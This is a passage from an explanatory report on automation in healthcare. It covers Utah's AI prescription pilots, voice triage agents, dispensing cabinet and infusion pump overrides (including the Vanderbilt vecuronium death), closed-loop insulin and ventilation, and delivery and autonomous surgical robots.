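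Mello's warning about "scope creep" is harder to dismiss. Once a system is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Under the agreement, the office's director can approve amendments in writing after consulting the licensing division. The known amendments have so far tightened the pilot by removing drugs and raising the threshold for phase two. But Pavelle hopes to add injectables, including some diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe. Oskowitz imagines AI ordering tests and analysing results while each doctor manages thousands more patients.

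### Utah's newer pilots

Seven months after the public launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its original term ran until October 2026, and it needed a new decision by the state to continue after that. Meanwhile, Utah had approved other companies, some under stricter conditions.

Legion Health's agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to hand the patient over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. August AI will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the company's first list has about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones. It also reports that the state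 required better links to patients' electronic health records and an outside evaluation.

Nolla Health's agent goes further by issuing first-time prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with an app, which scores their acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the service began in October. The app excludes children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. A mistake with an acne cream is less likely to be dangerous than one with a blood thinner, but the agent makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment with no earlier doctor's decision to rely on.

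The agreements reduce supervision in similar steps but differ in how closely the AI must agree with doctors. The figures for Nolla come from HealthDay's account and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A "hard stop" is a condition that requires sending the patient to a doctor.

| Pilot | Doctors approve each case first | Doctors review every case afterwards | Later sample | Agreement needed to advance |
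|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first doctor would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests. Its 97% agreement, which counts the more favourable of two doctors' opinions, would pass Nolla's test but fail Legion's. Whether a product passes can therefore depend on which opinion the state counts. These figures don't rank the products, because the drugs and patients differ.

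Nolla also met the medical board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This partly addresses the problem of a company's own doctors judging its product. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, still opposes AI that practises medicine on its own and doubts it can meet the standards expected of doctors.

A fourth company, Expect Fitness, will use AI to draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. The state has also signed framework agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health that let their departments propose their own pilots. At the announcement, Intermountain's Dan Liljenquist said that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*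 (2026). If he is right, fewer clinicians will also be available to supervise the agents.

### Agents on the phone

A voice agent talks with the caller, works out why she is calling, collects the details and either deals with the request or passes it to staff. A caller who wants to move an appointment is a useful check on the software, since she can hear the new date and object if it doesn't suit her. A caller with a symptom may not know which details matter, so she is less able to notice when the agent has missed one.

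Duke Cancer Institute is introducing Sage, an agent built by Ellipsis Health that has to tell these calls apart. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) describes how Sage collects information from callers and filters out nonclinical requests so that nurses can concentrate on symptoms and treatment side effects. In a pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses, who decide how urgently a patient needs care, fell from 75% to 26%. Duke is now extending the system to eight locations.

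The results come from the hospital and its vendor, and no independent group has published a check on them. The saving of 7,200 staff hours a year is a projection. If it covers all eight locations, it averages about 17 hours a week at each, or a little under half a full-time job.

The fall in calls shows that nurses have less to do, but it doesn't show whether the calls that need a nurse still reach one. Yesil gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can be a sign of life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. A patient might phone to postpone an appointment because she feels hot and tired. If the agent treats this as a scheduling request, it can book the new date correctly without the nurse ever learning about the fever. For every 10,000 calls, the change at Duke would mean 4,900 fewer go directly to a nurse. If 1% of those callers had an urgent symptom that the agent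 missed, that would be 49 patients. The real rate could be much lower, but to measure it, someone would have to review the calls that the agent did not pass on.

The agents that handle appointments in Intermountain's call centre do simpler work. The figures that the hospital system gave Becker's Hospital Review are for agents that do other tasks. Intermountain estimates that one agent saved 20,000 staff hours by sorting more than 150,000 internal IT requests over five months, or about eight minutes per request. It says another resolved some 35,000 questions from employees. The figures don't measure how often patients end up with the wrong appointment or how long callers wait for a person.

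HonorHealth, an Arizona health system, uses agents for tasks closer to clinical care, namely follow-up after discharge and tests before surgery. Its chief transformation officer, Jim Whitfill, reports "surprising acceptance" among patients and says staff can care for more people, but gives no numbers. HonorHealth has not yet expanded the agents beyond the departments that first tried them. Mass General Brigham has been more cautious and had not broadly introduced autonomous clinical agents by early 2026, because it wanted governance, security and monitoring in place first.

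## Machines that dispense drugs and adjust doses

Hospitals used machines to handle drugs long before they used AI agents to answer the phone. Dispensing cabinets and infusion pumps follow fixed rules, and staff can override most of them. Closed-loop devices change a patient's dose every few minutes without anyone approving each change, yet some have better trial evidence than the tools that need a clinician's signature.

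### Four checks between the order and the patient

In a well-equipped hospital, a doctor's order for an antibiotic drip passes four checks before the drug reaches the patient.

| Step | What the machine checks | What it cannot detect | How staff override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist verification | The dose, allergies and interactions, against the EHR | An allergy that nobody recorded, or an order for the wrong patient | The pharmacist dismisses the warning and approves the order |
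| Dispensing robot or cabinet | Whether the patient has a verified order for the drug | The wrong drug loaded into the right drawer | A nurse searches the whole stock by name |
| Barcode scan | The wristband and the package, against the order | Wrong contents under a correct label, or poor injection technique | The nurse skips the scan or dismisses the alert |
| Infusion pump | The programmed dose, against the hospital's limits for that drug | The wrong drug in the bag, or a line attached to the wrong patient | The nurse confirms the dose anyway, or runs the pump without the limits |

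A robot in the central pharmacy typically packs single doses, each with its own barcode. A cabinet on the ward unlocks a drawer when a nurse selects a drug. Cabinets seem to prevent mistakes in picking the drug but not in giving it. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* found eight dispensing errors before the cabinets arrived and none reported afterwards, while errors in giving drugs rose from 17 to 22. These numbers are too small to show that errors in giving drugs became more common, and hospitals that rely on reports miss most errors.

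Researchers find far more errors when they watch nurses at work. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, nurses made errors in 19.5% of doses before a hospital introduced both technologies and 15.8% afterwards. The rate of potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. After the change, the overall error rate was 13.0% for drugs that nurses scanned and still 19.5% for those they didn't, and all the remaining potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. Scanning therefore probably accounted for much of the improvement, although the study had no control group and the unscanned drugs may have been harder to give.

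*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* cites four systematic reviews suggesting that scanning reduces errors such as giving the wrong drug or dose, but does little to prevent doses given at the wrong time. Results varied a lot between hospitals, perhaps because staff used the scanners differently.

Nurses often have practical reasons for not scanning. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where wristband printers broke down, colleagues had taken the laptops, and spilled liquid medicine made barcodes unreadable. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, nurses left the computer in the corridor and memorised what to give, or worked from a printout and signed the electronic record later. The record may then look complete even though nobody did the bedside check.

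### Limits that nurses can and cannot pass

A smart infusion pump contains a drug library, the hospital's list of standard concentrations and dose limits. If a nurse programs a dose above a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is above a hard limit, the nurse must change it or stop using the library. The pump also shows an alert when the nurse changes the rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

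Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. There were about 33 alerts for every 100 infusions run with the library:

| Alert | Per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of all reprogrammed infusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible within the library | 68.0% |
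| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override, or about 100 per institution per day, and made a change in response to the rest. Many of the overrides were probably correct, because a nurse who is deliberately raising a dose triggers the rate-change alert each time. But frequent irrelevant alerts can cause alert fatigue, which leads nurses to dismiss important alerts too.

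Hard limits look far more effective, partly because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a "good catch". But a nurse can respond to such an alert by leaving the drug library and running the pump with no drug limits. Staff ran about 4% of infusions that way, and the data do not show how many of these followed a hard-limit alert. The researchers all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

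Hospitals can avoid some alerts by connecting the pump to the EHR, so that the pump takes the drug and rate from the order and the nurse only confirms them. In the health system described in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, manual overrides fell from 2.6% to 0.36% by October 2022, though these percentages use a different base from Souza and colleagues' figure. Staff did not use the connection in anaesthesia, resuscitation or emergency transport, so they still had to program pumps by hand when they were under the most pressure.

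### The override at Vanderbilt

A cabinet also needs an override, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait for a pharmacist. But nurses use the override in less urgent situations too. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on cabinets, attributes this to queues, poor training and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows.

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was too claustrophobic for a scan, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist verified the order at 2:49 pm. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping out across the unit and training a new colleague, searched the cabinet for "VE" under Murphey's name. Nothing came up, because the cabinet listed the drug as midazolam. At 2:59, Vaught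 used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, typed "VE" again and chose the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

Vaught then missed several warnings. The cabinet's screen displayed a red box stating that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's red top identified the drug as a paralysing agent, and the drug was a powder, while Versed is a liquid. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not recheck the name on the front. The scanning department had no barcode system, although the hospital planned to install one. Vaught injected the drug and left. About half an hour after she took the vial, staff called for help because Murphey had no pulse. Murphey died the next day.

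Vanderbilt fired Vaught but did not report the error to regulators, though the law required it to, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. An anonymous tip revealed the error. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She lost her licence and received three years of probation, according to HealthDay's *Nurse Convicted In Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into Cautionary Tale* (2026).

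Prosecutors called the override reckless. Vaught had told the state nursing board that overriding was "something we did as part of our practice every day", because a recent upgrade to the hospital's record system was causing delays at the cabinets. A former colleague called by the prosecution confirmed the delays and the use of overrides to avoid them.

The pharmacist had verified Murphey's sedative ten minutes earlier, however, so no delay was holding it up. This weakens the defence's explanation less than it seems to, because a drug filed under another name looks the same on the cabinet's screen as one that hasn't arrived yet. Vaught did what nurses usually did when a drug hadn't arrived.

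The prosecution's case was stronger on what happened after the override, when Vaught had the vial in her hand. The most detailed reply is *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects error reports from health workers. ISMP had already received reports of practitioners overlooking the same warnings on vials. It argues that recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and that Vaught probably saw none. Nurses had obtained almost two dozen drugs for Murphey through overrides in the days before her death, so another override gave Vaught little reason to slow down.

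ISMP openly sides with Vaught, but the verdict partly supports its view. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide and convicted her of the lesser charge, which covers failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. ISMP still considers the conviction unjust because it punished the last person in a chain of failures that included the two-letter search, the missing scanner and the storage of a paralysing drug among ordinary ones. A state agent testified that the health department also thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the department did not discipline the hospital.

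### Safer cabinets and a second Nashville case

One remedy is to require more letters in a search. "Versed" and "vecuronium" differ within their first five letters, and few cabinets hold two drugs that share all five. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (2022) found at least seven other mix-ups or near misses since 2019 after searches with three letters or fewer. In one, a patient bled after receiving the painkiller ketorolac instead of the anaesthetic ketamine.

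Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default. Its rival BD was planning to make five letters the default and let hospitals turn it off. The longer search can slow nurses down because they have to spell drug names correctly, sometimes in an emergency. One nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. She would rather hospitals lock up the few most dangerous drugs than make every search harder.

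Vanderbilt did some of this by removing vecuronium from the override list. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because doctors need it immediately when they insert a breathing tube in an emergency.

A nurse's bedside check also gives little protection if the pharmacy has already made the mistake. In August 2026, four patients at another Nashville hospital, Ascension Saint Thomas Midtown, received potassium phosphate in their spines instead of an anaesthetic before joint replacement surgery. At least one was left paralysed. Kraus (2026), in *State investigation into drug mix-up at Nashville hospital pharmacy*, reports that pharmacy technicians had been able to override the system without a pharmacist overseeing them, and that the state blamed failures in the hospital's management. The hospital has since, in effect, turned a soft limit into a hard one for a small group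 of drugs. According to NewsChannel 5's *One week after drug mix-up caused catastrophic complications in 4 patients*, staff must now stop and get independent verification after any scan alert for a spinal drug, and a second pharmacist makes a final check.

Hospitals also use software to monitor staff who handle drugs. A program can compare what staff take out with what they record giving, and flag anything missing. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a nurse who took leftover fentanyl for months at a Chattanooga hospital that used one such program, Sentri7. Colleagues noticed he was slurring his words. According to the state nursing board's order, the software should have flagged the discrepancies, but one specialist suspects the hospital was using it incorrectly. Sentri7's maker says it remains confident in the product.

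### How an insulin pump doses itself

Automated insulin delivery is the most widely used form of closed-loop control in medicine. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and too little or too much of it can kill them. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to a pump, which forecasts glucose about half an hour ahead and adjusts the insulin. Most systems are hybrids, meaning the user still has to enter meals.

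Designs differ, but a simple rule for an extra dose looks like this:

dose = 0.6 × [(predicted glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin]

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose, and active insulin is what remains from earlier doses. Suppose the pump predicts a glucose level of 230 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 110 and the correction factor is 40. Lowering glucose by 120 takes 3 units. If 0.5 units are still active, the patient needs 2.5 more, and the pump gives 60% of that, or 1.5 units. Giving only part of the dose leaves a margin for error in the forecast, and the pump can give more later if glucose stays high.

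Control-IQ, Tandem's insulin-dosing system, gives at most one automatic correction an hour, of up to 6 units, and stops all background insulin if it predicts a glucose level below 70 mg/dL. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so if glucose keeps falling, it can only sound an alarm to prompt the patient to eat some sugar.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 people to Control-IQ, which adjusts insulin doses automatically, or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points is about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

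Closed-loop insulin delivery also works on hospital wards, where nurses normally measure glucose and inject insulin. In *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery for Glycemic Control in Noncritical Care*, Bally and colleagues (2018) randomised 136 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to usual care or a fully automated system that did not need anyone to enter meals. Patients on the automated system had glucose levels between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 65.8% of the time, compared with 41.5% under usual care.

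The weak points are the sensor and the tubing. In the example above, suppose the sensor reads too high and the true forecast is 130 instead of 230. The 1.5 new units and the 0.5 active ones would together lower glucose by 80, to a dangerously low 50. The pump would not correct this while the sensor kept reading high. A false low reading makes the pump withhold insulin that the patient needs. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave false low readings, and linked the fault to 736 serious injuries and possibly seven deaths worldwide. Those figures cover all users of the sensors, including people who dosed themselves by hand.

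A blocked or dislodged tube is harder for the pump to detect. Pressure builds up behind a blockage, but at low flow rates the pump may take hours to detect it, and insulin leaking onto the skin doesn't raise the pressure. As glucose rises, the controller increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. One participant in the Control-IQ trial developed ketoacidosis this way after the tubing set failed. Pumps therefore warn users when glucose stays high. If the sensor signal is lost for about 20 minutes, Control-IQ returns to a preset insulin rate.

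The patient, rather than a clinician, is expected to step in when any of these failures occurs. The clinician chooses settings such as the correction factor and reviews weeks of downloaded data at the next appointment.

### Ventilators and anaesthetic machines

Clinicians supervise closed-loop ventilation much more closely. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, describes a ventilator mode that measures the oxygen in the patient's blood through the skin and the carbon dioxide in each exhaled breath. The ventilator then adjusts the size and rate of the breaths, the oxygen supply and the pressure that keeps the lungs open. The trial limits the software to setting that pressure between 5 and 12 centimetres of water and oxygen between 30% and 100%.

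A caregiver starts the mode, usually within ten minutes of the patient's arrival in intensive care, and can change the oxygen target. The ventilator measures carbon dioxide in the breath, but the level in the blood is what matters, so staff also run a blood test and shift the ventilator's target if the two readings differ by 5 millimetres of mercury or more. Without the blood test, the ventilator could hold the breath reading steady at a level that was wrong for the patient.

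The trial results are less impressive than those for insulin. *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation* tested whether this mode reduces the energy that the ventilator transfers to the lungs, which can injure them. It found no reduction overall, but did find one in patients who were making no effort to breathe. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* describes a crossover design in which each patient spent three hours in each mode, which is too short to show whether anyone recovers sooner. *Comparison Between Synchronized Intermittent Mandatory Ventilation (SIMV) and Adaptive Support Ventilation (ASV)* cites earlier studies in which patients came off the ventilator sooner with an older, simpler automated mode.

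In anaesthesia, the controller usually aims for a value on the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the patient's brain waves. The target during surgery is usually 40 to 60. Liu and colleagues (2006), in *Titration of Propofol for Anesthetic Induction and Maintenance Guided by the Bispectral Index*, compared a closed-loop system with manual control in 164 patients. The closed-loop system kept patients in the target range 89% of the time, compared with 70% under manual control.

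This is a real gain in precision, but the test favours the machine, which only had to keep the index in range. An anaesthetist also watches blood pressure, bleeding and the surgeon. She can deepen the anaesthetic just before the first cut, while the controller can respond only after the brain waves change. Muscle activity and electrical surgical tools can also distort the brain-wave signal.

To take over, the anaesthetist switches the pump to manual and sets the rate herself. She needs to know what rate the machine had set and whether the patient's state or a bad signal caused the last change. Without this information, she faces the problem Bainbridge described, of an operator who lacks a current picture of the process. However, an anaesthetist who has stayed in the room and watched the other monitors is better placed than an operator called in from elsewhere.

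### Why some machines can run with little review

An insulin pump that acts on every reading makes nearly 300 adjustments a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. It can run without approval because its task is narrow and it can measure the number it is trying to control. Later readings also reveal a poor dose, usually soon enough for the pump to reduce the next one, and hard limits restrict the harm in the meantime. Scribe software has no comparable sensor to detect that it left out an allergy, and a prescription renewal agent may get no sign for months that a drug was the wrong choice.

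If a closed-loop device's sensor fails, its feedback becomes misleading. Whether the device needs a person nearby depends on how much time there would be for a rescue, which varies by drug. Someone whose insulin tube has blocked usually has hours to notice, but a patient who stops breathing has minutes.

Murphey had no such feedback after her injection. Staff in the scanning department could see her on camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. An ordinary oxygen monitor with an alarm could have alerted them within minutes, whichever drug was in the syringe. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) records that Vanderbilt rewrote its policies to require staff to monitor patients after giving them high-risk drugs.

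## Robots on the ward and in the operating room

Hospital robots work in less predictable conditions than an insulin pump, which controls a single number that it can measure. A robot that delivers medicines has to deal with closed doors, full lifts and people in the way, and a surgical robot works on tissue that moves and bleeds. Delivery robots travel on their own but often get stuck and need a person's help, while surgeons still control every movement of most surgical robots.

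### Delivery and disinfection robots

TUG, a motorised cart made by Aethon, navigates using a built-in map and sensors. According to Security Affairs, it communicates with lifts, automatic doors and fire alarms over Wi-Fi. In one study described in *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, pharmacy staff summoned the robot, entered its stops and loaded the drugs, and nurses unloaded them on the ward. The robot did not carry controlled drugs or drugs that patients needed immediately.

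TUG robots cut the pharmacy's average time from receiving an order to sending it out by 29.6% and saved an estimated $14,100 a year. But nurses had to take over sorting and storing the drugs from technicians, so part of the saving came from shifting work to nurses. The robots were also sometimes out of service because of problems with the carts and the power supply.

Manufacturers report much larger savings. Diligent Robotics makes Moxi, a one-armed robot that can open doors and use lifts. The company says Moxi saved staff at Mary Washington Healthcare 14,300 hours over 27,500 deliveries, or about 31 minutes per delivery. But the robots travelled 4,600 miles, or about 270 metres per delivery, which a person can walk in three or four minutes. For the company's figure to be right, waiting for lifts and returning to interrupted work would have to account for most of the time saved.

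Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes a much worse experience at MultiCare, a hospital system in Washington state. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse, said that Moxi got lost between floors and stalled at lifts, and eventually needed a handler to walk with it. She and her colleagues would not send blood samples with it, because a late sample might be unusable and have to be drawn again. One MultiCare hospital dropped the robot in July 2024 and another in August 2025. Diligent says it kept engineers on site, and that the early work at MultiCare helped it improve how the robot uses lifts.

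These accounts come from a few hospitals that had poor results, and robots have done better elsewhere. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* cites a 2020 American Nurses Association assessment in three Texas hospitals, where Moxi improved nurses' productivity but struggled in crowded halls. In a Mayo Clinic pilot, a different robot carried laboratory specimens without an escort and completed every task. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* describes this pilot in a review of the field, but warns that published evidence on mobile robots in laboratories is sparse and often comes from vendors.

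The building probably explains some of the difference. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that robots have a harder time in hospitals made up of several buildings joined by long corridors and lifts. He also said that a nurse walking down a corridor may hear a patient gasping or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor. Nurses would lose those chances to notice something if robots took over all their carrying. In *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,830 transports by nurses during seven days of observation in two rural Bavarian clinics.

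Delivery robots can also get in people's way. Moxi weighs about 135 kilograms, and a nurse at Tacoma General said one wedged a colleague into the corner of a lift, where she had to stay until the robot reached its floor. In 2022, the security firm Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the server that controls TUG robots, so an attack could affect many robots at once. The Hacker News (2022) quotes a warning from the US cybersecurity agency that attackers could gain full control of the robots' functions. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department, lists every version of the server before 24 as affected.

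Robots that disinfect rooms usually use ultraviolet light. The light can injure skin and eyes, so staff have to clear people from the room first and keep everyone out until the robot has finished. It also misses surfaces in shadow and works poorly through dirt, so cleaners still wipe the room down by hand.

### Who controls a surgical robot

"Robotic surgery" usually means that a person is operating through a machine. With the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient and watches through a camera inside the body. The robot's instruments copy her hand movements. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025.

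In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a six-level scale of autonomy for medical robots. Lee, Baker and colleagues applied a similar scale, without a level 0, to the 49 robots they found in FDA records from 2015 to 2023 (*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 2024).

| Level | What the robot does | Example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | A purely hand-controlled robot arm | Counted under level 1 |
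| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or steadies the surgeon, who stays in control | An arm that keeps a saw inside the planned area | 42 (86%) |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon has set | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a planned path | 4 (8%) |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for this patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which plans a joint replacement and mills the bone | 3 (6%) |
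| 4. High autonomy | Plans and carries out a series of surgical tasks under supervision | Experimental systems only, by this count | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a surgeon | None | 0 |

Experts disagree about the level of autonomy of some robots. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a review, puts most commercial robots at level 0. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. The robots do the same thing in each account, so the difference depends on how much autonomy an author attributes to a machine that follows a surgeon-approved plan.

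Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's autonomy level is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. One of the three level 3 robots harvests hair follicles, while a level 1 robot may work beside a major artery. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data, though these included all three at level 3.

Supervision at levels 2 and 3 combines approval before release with standby takeover. The surgeon accepts or changes the plan, then watches the robot carry it out and stops it if necessary. This works well for bone, which holds still and looks much the same during the operation as it did on the scan. Soft tissue changes shape as soon as an instrument touches it, so a plan made beforehand quickly goes out of date.

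### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

In 2022, the Johns Hopkins robot STAR performed automated surgery on the bowel of a live pig, but according to The Robot Report, it needed specially marked tissue and a predetermined plan. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues describe the university's next system, which used neither. With no surgeon at the controls, a da Vinci robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders, a key phase of gallbladder removal.

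Two AI models controlled the robot. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, explains how they worked together:

1. Every three seconds, the first model looked at the five latest camera images and chose the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. It also judged whether something had gone wrong. If so, it issued a correction instead, such as moving the right arm to the right.
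3. The second model turned the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement.
4. The robot paused when it needed new clips or a different tool, and a person supplied them.

The models learned from about 17 hours of recordings in which people operated on 34 pig gallbladders. Some recordings began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover from it. In tests, the robot missed a grasp, overshot with the clip applier and once aimed to clip both tubes together. It corrected itself each time.

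Recovering from errors matters because small ones are almost certain in a long procedure. The first model chose the correct next step 97% of the time. Five minutes of surgery would involve about 100 such choices, so roughly three would be wrong. The model chose the right correction from 18 possible movements only 70% of the time, but it could look again three seconds later.

The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight test gallbladders. This is impressive, but eight trials leave a lot of uncertainty, since a robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all eight. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

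The gallbladders had also been removed from the animals before the experiment, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not have to free them from the liver. The robot still performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but dye does not keep flowing from a cut artery and hiding it, as blood can.

### Moving to live animals

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported training a model to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 attempts at the operation on four rabbits, and trained the model on the recordings. The model then used two robot arms to operate on four other rabbits and completed the operation in three. It used an electric cutting tool, apparently the first time a learned system had done so in a live animal. All four rabbits it operated on survived the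 week of observation.

This robot worked on living tissue but made fewer decisions than SRT-H. A surgeon placed the instruments and pressed a key to tell the model which phase of the operation it was in. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the camera image, but its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon had left one robot arm in a position from which the robot could not safely continue. A safety program stopped the robot before the model could move it, and the surgeon finished by hand.

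Other researchers have used robots for smaller tasks that assist the surgeon. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) describes trials in live pigs in which a learned system grasped the bowel and held it back while a person controlled the other instrument. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested whether a robot could learn to follow the thread while a surgeon stitches, and concluded that this is a feasible goal.

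### Taking over during an operation

A surgeon may have to take over the instruments or remove the robot from the patient. With an autonomous robot, she might have only a few seconds to take over. In the rabbits, the model had control for 15 to 34 seconds and ran the electric cutter for 3 to 5 of those seconds. A surgeon who waited until the cutting looked wrong would probably have been too late to prevent some damage, so she would have to recognise the mistake while the instrument was still approaching.

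There is little direct research on how well surgeons do this. The closest evidence comes from emergencies with robots that surgeons operate themselves, in which staff must undock the robot by pulling out the instruments, detaching the arms and moving the machine away.

In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) simulated a cardiac arrest on a manikin with six teams in Dresden. The teams took an average of 58 seconds to begin chest compressions in the first round and 32 seconds in a third, unannounced round several months later. Some of the improvement came from simple steps such as turning on the lights, since surgeons often operate robots in a darkened room. Only a third of the teams did this in the first round, but all of them did in the third.

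In the simulation, undocking took 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 seconds with Hugo, a newer robot. Compressions still began about equally soon, partly because the teams using Hugo sometimes started before detaching every arm. In an earlier study of real operations, the same staff took 4.0 and 5.6 minutes, respectively, for routine undocking. A real emergency might take longer than the simulation because a patient, unlike a manikin, can bleed or tear.

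Bleeding makes undocking more difficult, because one of the robot's arms may be holding the damaged vessel closed. For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked 52 experts, mostly surgeons and surgical assistants, to agree on a procedure. The surgeon should announce the emergency and name the arm controlling the bleeding, and the team should repeat which arm to leave alone. If there is time, that arm stays in place until someone has another way to control the bleeding. In the most urgent cases, a trained assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon has left the console and scrubbed.

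To give those instructions, the surgeon must know what each arm is holding and which vessels have been clipped or cut. She knows this if she has been operating herself. If an autonomous robot has been operating, she knows it only if she has been watching closely enough, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described.

Practice helps the team do its part. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study in which 20 simulations cut the time to switch from robotic to open surgery by 55.2%. Many of the errors came from doing steps in the wrong order. Yet only 28 of Ryan and colleagues' 52 experts worked in a unit with a formal protocol for undocking the robot.

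### Operating from another city

In remote surgery, the surgeon controls the robot over a network. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, a randomised trial, compared it with ordinary robotic surgery in 72 patients having prostate or kidney operations. HealthDay reports that remote surgery was no less successful at distances of 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres. Signals took an average of between 20 and 48 milliseconds to travel there and back.

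Longer distances mean longer delays. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations between Asia and the Middle East with an average delay of 164 milliseconds. An instrument moving at two centimetres a second travels about three millimetres in that time, so a surgeon has to slow down near delicate tissue. The connection never failed in these operations, but there were far too few of them to estimate how often a rare fault would occur.

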